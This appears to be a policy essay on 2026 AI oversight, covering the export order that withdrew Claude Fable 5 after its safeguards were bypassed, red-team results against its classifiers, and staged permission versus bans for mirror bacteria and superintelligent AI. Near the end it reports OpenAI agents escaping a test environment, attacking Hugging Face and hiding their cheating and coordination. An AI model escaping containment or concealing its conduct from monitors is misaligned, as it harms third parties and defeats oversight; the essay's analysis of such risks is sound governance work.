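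An auditor can find out whether a control exists and whether it works, so these checks address both kinds of certainty. But a bad audit may not stop a release, because in Mascellino's account none of the four layers requires companies to wait for the auditor's findings, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

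The accord's safeguards are still mostly promises. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they agreed to audits before deciding what the auditors should measure. The federal government can also act without a company's consent, as it had done in June, when an export order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

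## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department, which controls exports, barred foreign nationals from using it without a licence, after a report that people could get round its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it withdrew the model for everyone. By the time Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had tested one new safeguard and promised several others, and the government had decided this was enough.

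### From release to return

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

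| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on early government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign national's access, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
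| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

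Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The main safeguard was the choice of users, which officials could check against a list of names. Fable 5 was for anyone, so its return depended much more on safeguards in the software.

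### What Anthropic changed

Smaller AI systems, called safety classifiers, screen Fable 5's requests and answers. Security work is hard to screen because a defender looking for a flaw to repair may ask the same question as an attacker looking for one to exploit. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited ones, such as writing ransomware, to harmless ones, such as fixing a known flaw. The two middle groups, one high-risk and one low-risk, cover tasks that could help either defenders or attackers.

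Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The petrol depot could similarly set its switch to trip well below the rim of the tank, which wastes some space but leaves a margin for error. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. The company argued that the Amazon researchers had got into this margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it.

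Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. When it blocks a request, the user is told and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, a classifier that caught 99 of them and flagged 1% of harmless requests would block about 10,000 harmless requests. Because a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, the harm is fairly mild, which makes a wide safety margin easier to justify.

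### Tests and promises on 30 June

The letter that ended the restrictions lists three commitments by Anthropic. The table sets them beside the safeguards that somebody had already tested.

| | Safeguard | State on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | A classifier for the reported technique | Blocked it in over 99% of cases |
| Tested | Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Tried by the Commerce Department's testing centre |
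| Promised | Look for security risks and deal with them | Monitoring in use, and a programme for outsiders to report weaknesses about to open |
| Promised | Work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models | Nearly two years of joint testing, but no agreed standard |
| Promised | Tell the government about malicious activity | A commitment to notify officials |

Anthropic added that it would give officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, share its findings about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The exact terms of the commitments in the letter were still undisclosed in mid-July, according to Spencer Fane.

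Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This was in effect a conditional approval. The threat gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promises, stronger than Covis's reason to finish with Makena quickly. But Lutnick did not define what would count as a failure, and he offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

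### What the 99% figure supports

The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. The company does not give the number of attempts, but a few hundred would be enough to support the figure, and software can make that many quickly. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is weak evidence about how well the classifier would block other techniques. Suppose the reported technique accounted for a tenth of the harmful help that attackers could get from Fable 5. Blocking 99% of it would remove 9.9% of the total. In the formula for residual risk, R(1 − p × e), the new classifier's e would be about 0.1, even though it had passed its test at 0.99. Attackers look for ways around safeguards, and if they switched to another technique, e would be lower still.

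The evidence about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole came from broader tests. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. SC Media reports that the UK institute got past the safeguards within a few hours for single questions and after about two days for some tasks with several steps, but did not manage a complete long attack. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' strength.

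These tests support giving the safeguards substantial but partial credit. They suggest that misuse was difficult but also show that a skilled team could make progress within days. Anthropic said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Part of the protection therefore depended on how quickly the company would notice and respond to an attack, which the tests did not measure.

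### The government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane repeats the phrase, but its public source is Anthropic, which needed the approval. Anthropic's announcement does not describe the centre's methods, how long the tests took or what got past the safeguards.

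Days after the executive order of 2 June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the people who prepared them, and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

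The centre's reported verdict is also hard to reconcile with the order. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is unclear why Fable 5 had to come off the market, or why the new classifier was enough to bring it back. Lutnick said he withdrew the controls based on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a product reaches a user it should not, such as a foreign intelligence service. He may have had good evidence that these risks had fallen, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the credit went to the classifier and how much to the promises.

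### Was the order proportionate?

Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It warned that if the government withdrew models for faults this narrow, no leading developer could release anything new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter making a similar argument. According to SC Media, the group behind the letter, led by a former Facebook security chief, argued that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

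Officials described the danger and the company's conduct very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

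The comparison with weaker models is a strong argument that Fable 5 added little risk by giving the Amazon researchers the particular answers they obtained. A safety case would count only the added risk, which is small if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But the bypass was also evidence about the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release without them. If people could easily defeat the safeguards, the public would have something close to Mythos 5.

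The less surprising Amazon's report was, the less it should have worried officials. Suppose an official had thought there was a 5% chance that the safeguards were seriously weak. Suppose also that a report like Amazon's had a 90% chance of appearing within days if the safeguards were weak, and a 50% chance if they were strong, since Anthropic expected people to find minor bypasses. The report would then raise the chance of serious weakness from 5% to about 9%. That justifies urgent testing, and it might justify a withdrawal if the possible harm is great enough. But it is a weak basis for an unexplained worldwide order, unless officials had other evidence that they did not release.

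An earlier political dispute with Anthropic makes the government's motive harder to judge. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this dispute led some people to suspect that the government was singling Anthropic out. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss, though the suspicion does not show that the security concern was false.

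### Could Commerce use export law?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public comment. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

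It is unclear whether using Fable 5 from abroad involves an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought Commerce lacked this power. Commerce could have tried to put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the administration had abandoned the rule that would have created a category for model weights, as the Harvard Law Review explains.

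The order was also unusually broad. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Commerce required a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had skipped required consultation and public notice. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a hearing in July that other agencies had not needed to review the letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Withdrawing the order left these questions unanswered.

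### Licensing without published criteria

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set out a voluntary approach in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The executive order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

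The agencies had until 1 August to design this system, so Fable 5 came out before it existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The executive order also sets no standard that a model's safeguards must meet.

Critics with different politics think the government introduced licensing anyway. The free-market R Street Institute calls the Fable order the mandatory approval system that the president had ruled out. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites the government's later dealings with OpenAI. The company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared the model for a broad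 launch in July. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

The best defence of Commerce is that it acted fast and could reverse its decision. The FDA took about four years to remove Makena after its trial ended, while Fable 5 was withdrawn within hours and returned in less than three weeks. A regulator that suspects a serious danger may need that power, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process. Some secrecy about the tests also makes sense, because details could help attackers, but the government could publish who decides, what kind of evidence a developer must supply and how it can appeal without revealing those details.

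The White House has kept the rest of the framework private too. Companies reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and the administration said it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's contents and legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A developer outside the process therefore cannot know in advance which tests would earn its safeguards credit.

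### The promises by December 2026

Anthropic has visibly done some of what it announced. It opened the programme for researchers to report bypasses, published a list of what its classifiers are meant to block, and released a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass is. R&D World reports that Anthropic has also worked with the government on a programme that gives selected American organisations access to Mythos for life sciences.

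The draft scale runs from 0 to 4. It combines how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero. By Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would probably have rated zero or close to it, so a government that adopted the scale would be accepting the company's side of the June dispute. Comparing a bypass with other available tools is sensible when one company is making a decision. But as every company's models improve, the same bypass gets a lower rating, even though attackers can do more than before.

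This evidence does not establish whether Anthropic has kept the three commitments in Lutnick's letter. A new reporting programme is evidence that the company is looking for risks, but not of how quickly it fixes them. Reports of malicious activity go to the government, which would be the first to know if one was missing.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards for the successor model, Fable 5.1. It still aimed to block potentially dangerous exchanges but allowed users to search for some vulnerabilities. That may be a reasonable correction, since the earlier safety margin blocked a lot of useful defensive work. Outsiders do not have the terms of the June commitments, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic needed the government's agreement to make the change.

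## Staged permission or a ban: mirror bacteria and superintelligent AI

The Commerce Department could force Claude Fable 5 off the market in an afternoon because the model ran on computers that its maker controlled, but nobody could recall a bacterium that had spread through soil and seawater. When harm is irreversible, a review body can let the developer take one small step and see what happens, or it can refuse outright, however good the proposed safeguard looks. Scientists are debating this choice for mirror bacteria, a form of life that does not yet exist, as are AI companies and politicians for AI more capable than people.

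### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should change a decision. Suppose a company wants to dam a wild valley, and nobody knows how much people will value the valley in twenty years. If the government waits, it can still approve the dam later, but it cannot get the valley back once the dam is built. Waiting has extra value because the government can use what it learns in the meantime. A calculation that uses an average guess for every unknown and ignores the chance of learning more overvalues the dam.

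The same reasoning can favour starting small. Suppose a safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. The activity is worth 100 if the safeguard works, and causes 10,000 in damage if the safeguard fails at full scale.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A first stage that exposes 1% of the harm and reveals whether the safeguard works | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 | 80 |
| A first stage that exposes all the harm | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 | −910 |
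| A ban | No benefit and no damage | 0 |

The safeguard is equally good in the first two rows, so only the size of the first stage makes one permission sensible and the other terrible. If that stage risks a share s of the harm, staged permission is worth 90 − 1,000s, so it is better than a ban only when s is below 9%.

The example assumes that the first stage always gives the right answer. If a faulty safeguard has a chance m of passing and the developer then goes to full scale, the value falls to 80 − 990m, and the ban is better once m is above about 8%. The example also assumes that somebody stops the activity when the safeguard fails, but the FDA took about four years to remove Makena from the market after its failed trial.

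The value of 0 for a ban is just as uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that somebody ignores the ban and goes straight to full scale, the ban is worth −91. On the other hand, researchers may be able to find out whether the safeguard works without exposing anyone to harm. The government could then lift the ban if it does, and waiting would be worth up to 90. If the delay reduced the benefit by 30%, waiting would still be worth 63, which is less than the small first stage but far more than the large one.

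Finally, nobody knows how likely something entirely new is to fail, and the worst outcome may be much larger than 10,000. If it is 10 million, even the 1% stage has an expected loss of 10,000, and the ban is clearly better.

### A small first stage in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how a physician's oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. The last column of the table gives the error rate that Utah could rule out with 95% confidence if the physician found no errors.

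| Patients | What the physician does | Error rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Above about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards | Above about 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage puts patients at very little risk. A wrong prescription reaches a patient only if the physician also misses the mistake, and the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The results are also fairly easy to judge, since a doctor can look at the same case and say whether the choice was reasonable. Five hundred patients would probably be too few to reveal a problem that affects one person in 10,000, but that is tolerable for an acne cream.

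A good stage needs a limit on how many errors the system can make and still move on, as well as a count of patients. A physician who has approved ninety sensible prescriptions may also read the next ten less carefully. Even so, Utah can learn a lot from the pilot at little risk. The state already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, so the pilot extends a permission given for an easier task.

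### What mirror bacteria would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. The National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation by some of the scientists who have warned about mirror bacteria, puts the creation of one 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) say in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that they know of no researchers trying to make one.

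Scientists once thought that reversing the molecules would itself be a safeguard. As *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a sandbox for experiments, because it would neither affect other life nor catch its diseases. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells.

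In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They argue that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous because their molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and microscopic predators that keep bacteria in check. If these defences fail to recognise mirror bacteria, they could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Most of the scientists say they were sceptical of the danger at first. They call their analysis uncertain but cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

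### Why the warning gave containment no credit

Scientists could try to weaken a mirror bacterium so that it depends on a substance found only in the laboratory. This resembles the weakened bacteria that NIH accepted in the 1970s once they had passed its tests. Adamala and colleagues expect that such a safeguard would reduce the chance of escape. They still recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", for several reasons:

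- **Accidents.** The bacterium could evolve out of its dependence, or somebody could make a mistake. Several independent weaknesses would lower the chance of escape but not remove it. Sealed laboratories also have accidents with some regularity.
- **Misuse.** Once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, somebody else could make a version without the weakness.
- **No remedy.** Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the world's wild plants and animals.
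- **Little to gain.** The most plausible use of mirror bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, and chemists can already make those in other ways.

The point about misuse is the strongest, because no laboratory test could resolve it. Even if tests show that a weakened strain dies outside the laboratory, the laboratory that made it cannot control whether future scientists, governments and terrorists use that strain or one without the safeguard.

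The accident argument depends more on how bad an escape would be. NIH could tolerate some survivors from a spill because it expected most escapes to do little or no harm. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that even a small initial population of mirror organisms could spread widely.

Kalra and colleagues also explain that permission in stages would not solve the problem, because the first successful experiment might be the point when containment and defence become impossible. They add that *adaptive governance*, in which governments adjust the rules as they learn, gives little protection because there are few reliable early warning signs. In the example above, the stage that creates the first mirror bacterium would expose the world to all or most of the harm. NIH deferred its most dangerous gene-splicing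 experiments in 1976 for a similar reason.

### Scientists who doubt the danger

One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled how mirror and ordinary microbes would compete for food. Some nutrients suit only ordinary life, some would suit only mirror life, and some have no handedness, so both could use them. Mirror bacteria would have to live mostly on the shared nutrients and compete for them with established microbes. In one version of the abstract, the researchers concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely. In the more cautious version that Astrobiology.com published in June 2026, they wrote that mirror organisms "might face severe limitations".

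Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, reply that many of the models assume mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 10% a day and lose 10% a day, 8 points of it to viruses and predators. A mirror version that finds half as much food grows by only 5% a day. If it also loses 10%, it dies out, but if viruses and predators don't attack it, it loses only 2% and spreads. When Pla-Mauri and colleagues added predators that ate only ordinary bacteria to their own model, mirror bacteria could invade. They considered this a special case that applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues answer that deaths from viruses and predators are common in surface waters, living soils and animal bodies.

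The reply seems right about what the models show, although several of its authors signed the 2024 warning and so are defending their own work. Neither side can measure how fast a mirror bacterium would grow or die in a real pond. The starvation argument may justify a lower estimate of the probability of disaster, but it does not make the first stage any smaller. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would raise the large first stage only to −1, still slightly worse than a ban. The sceptics would have to show that disaster is very unlikely, and the more damage it could do, the stronger their evidence would have to be.

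The claim about immunity is also unsettled. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that some ordinary bacteria have mirror-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and that the immune system can make antibodies against them. It describes mammals as "not completely defenseless" but predicts that other important parts of the immune response would fail. Others have suggested that the immune system might detect a mirror cell by the sugars on its surface.

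### Fears for useful research

Many critics of early restrictions worry more about hampering research on mirror molecules than about losing the chance to make mirror bacteria. Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China who works on such molecules, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far beyond current science, while the molecules already have uses. Mirror-image drugs can last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune reaction, and researchers are developing dozens of them. Zhu compared early restrictions to banning gene splicing long before it produced insulin.

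Others agree that it is too soon for restrictions. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who calls the concerns "very theoretical" and bans on research and funding premature. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, the drug developer Sven Klussmann warns against restricting research too early. Klussmann has a commercial interest because his company makes mirror-image drugs, but he also knows what work a badly written rule could stop.

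The two sides are closer than they sound. They disagree mainly about how early on the path to a mirror bacterium restrictions should begin. Zhu thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit the creation of anything that could endanger human health or the environment. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, but they do want to prevent the production of certain components that would bring a mirror bacterium within reach.

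Zhu would wait to write rules until somebody assembles an ordinary living cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so Zhu thinks there would still be time. This is a good first stage because the ordinary cell would not carry the special dangers of a mirror one, and everyone could see that it had been made. But the plan works only if governments can agree on effective rules before somebody takes the remaining steps to a mirror cell, and Kalra and colleagues class laws and treaties among the measures with long lead times.

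Some researchers see benefits in mirror bacteria themselves. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium where Japanese scientists discussed new drugs and materials, such as mirror silk, and estimates of their economic value. If mirror life would speed up this work considerably, a ban would give up more benefits than the 2024 warning implies. But many of these products are molecules that chemists may find ways to make without mirror organisms.

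### Learning without making the organism

The best argument for a ban on mirror bacteria is that scientists can keep learning while it is in force. For example, they can test antibiotics without making a mirror bacterium, because a mirror drug should act on an ordinary bacterium in the same way that an ordinary drug would act on a mirror one. A review of *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports that mirror versions of four approved antibiotics had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria, so the existing drugs would probably fail against mirror bacteria. The results were more hopeful for vaccines, as the team got a strong antibody response to some mirror fragments of bacterial protein by attaching them to a carrier.

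The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has drawn up a list of similar experiments and supports them with grants. Its biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that the next big thing to check is whether the immune system really would miss mirror bacteria. None of this work requires creating the organism or coming closer to creating it. Learning this way is the value of waiting that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described. Waiting gives up little here, since nobody could make a mirror bacterium today even with permission.

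A ban that allows for learning also needs criteria for ending it. At a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo said that scientists who called for a pause on heritable gene editing had made ending it depend on a "societal consensus" they did not define. She said that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled call for prohibition.

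The proposals on mirror life do somewhat better. A statement signed at a 2025 Asilomar conference says nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Adamala and colleagues set a similar condition. Both make the ban depend on evidence about the danger. Proof that ordinary immune systems destroy mirror cells might therefore help lift it, but a better containment system would not. Neither specifies how much proof would be enough. Some vagueness is reasonable this early, but scientists could at least list in advance the results that would make them reconsider.

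No such ban was in force in February 2026, when Ireland reported that several American funders had refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, but Charo noted that it had no enforcement mechanism. For now, much of the restraint comes from the cost of the research. Cuéllar and colleagues cite estimates that a concerted effort would take $500 million to $1 billion, which gives a few large funders considerable influence. That influence may not last, because the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026, as quoted by BBC Science Focus, that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people might try.

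Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers before anyone can create mirror life. They also want the United States to commit to never developing it, even if it suspects another country of doing so. A country gains nothing by making its own mirror bacteria in response to another country's, and a secret programme would give rivals a reason to start one.

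### Proposals to ban or limit superintelligent AI

Politicians and AI companies disagree about whether superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, should face a similar ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill that combines a ban with a pause. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, set out its main terms:

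| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligent AI |
| Pause | Advanced AI development stops until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | The United States seeks agreements, and uses measures such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere |

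The ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because it would include a system that was only as capable as a person. Charo gives a cautionary example from biology, where some early bans on human cloning also covered laboratory work unrelated to making babies.

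On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on staged limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

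The proposal is structured as a staged permission, but so far it resembles Anthropic's ASL-4 in 2023, when the company promised adequate safeguards without a test of what is adequate. There is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop. According to Constantin, the company says that an agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that in September it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". But a company that pauses after an incident might not wait at a limit while its competitors go ahead.

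### The trouble with the proposed yardstick

For the limits to work, companies need to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and measure it after *pretraining*, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

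In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not register *reinforcement learning*, the later phase in which a model learns to solve problems and complete tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

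| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but were 15.5 points apart on the index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, as three of them had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

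Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change the loss figure by setting up the training or the test differently. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

These objections are strong, but they apply to relying on a single measure, not to staged limits themselves. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but also harder to turn into a single limit that a company must not exceed. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the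 abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, explain that the definition of this work would have to cover it even if companies relabelled it to avoid the limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. A regulator could apply such a limit without knowing how capable a model is, but the limit would slow development without showing whether any safeguard works.

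### Can an AI stage be small, readable and reversible?

Testing a slightly more capable model in a closed environment risks only a small part of the possible harm, provided the environment contains it. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The test spread further than its designers intended, but it was still small enough for people to investigate and respond. They might not get that chance with a system able to outwit everyone watching it, and testing such a system would then be much like making the first mirror bacterium.

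The agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, which makes test results harder to trust. In the earlier example, a first stage was worse than a ban once a faulty safeguard had more than about an 8% chance of passing. A model that conceals what it is doing could push that chance much higher. Altman and Brockman are therefore right to make the first limit depend on monitoring. But their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had aligned and monitored its models well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

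Interpreting the result also takes time. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A wait gives testers a chance to find problems before the model helps build its successor. But under staged permission the next step depends on evidence, which a two-week wait may not produce.

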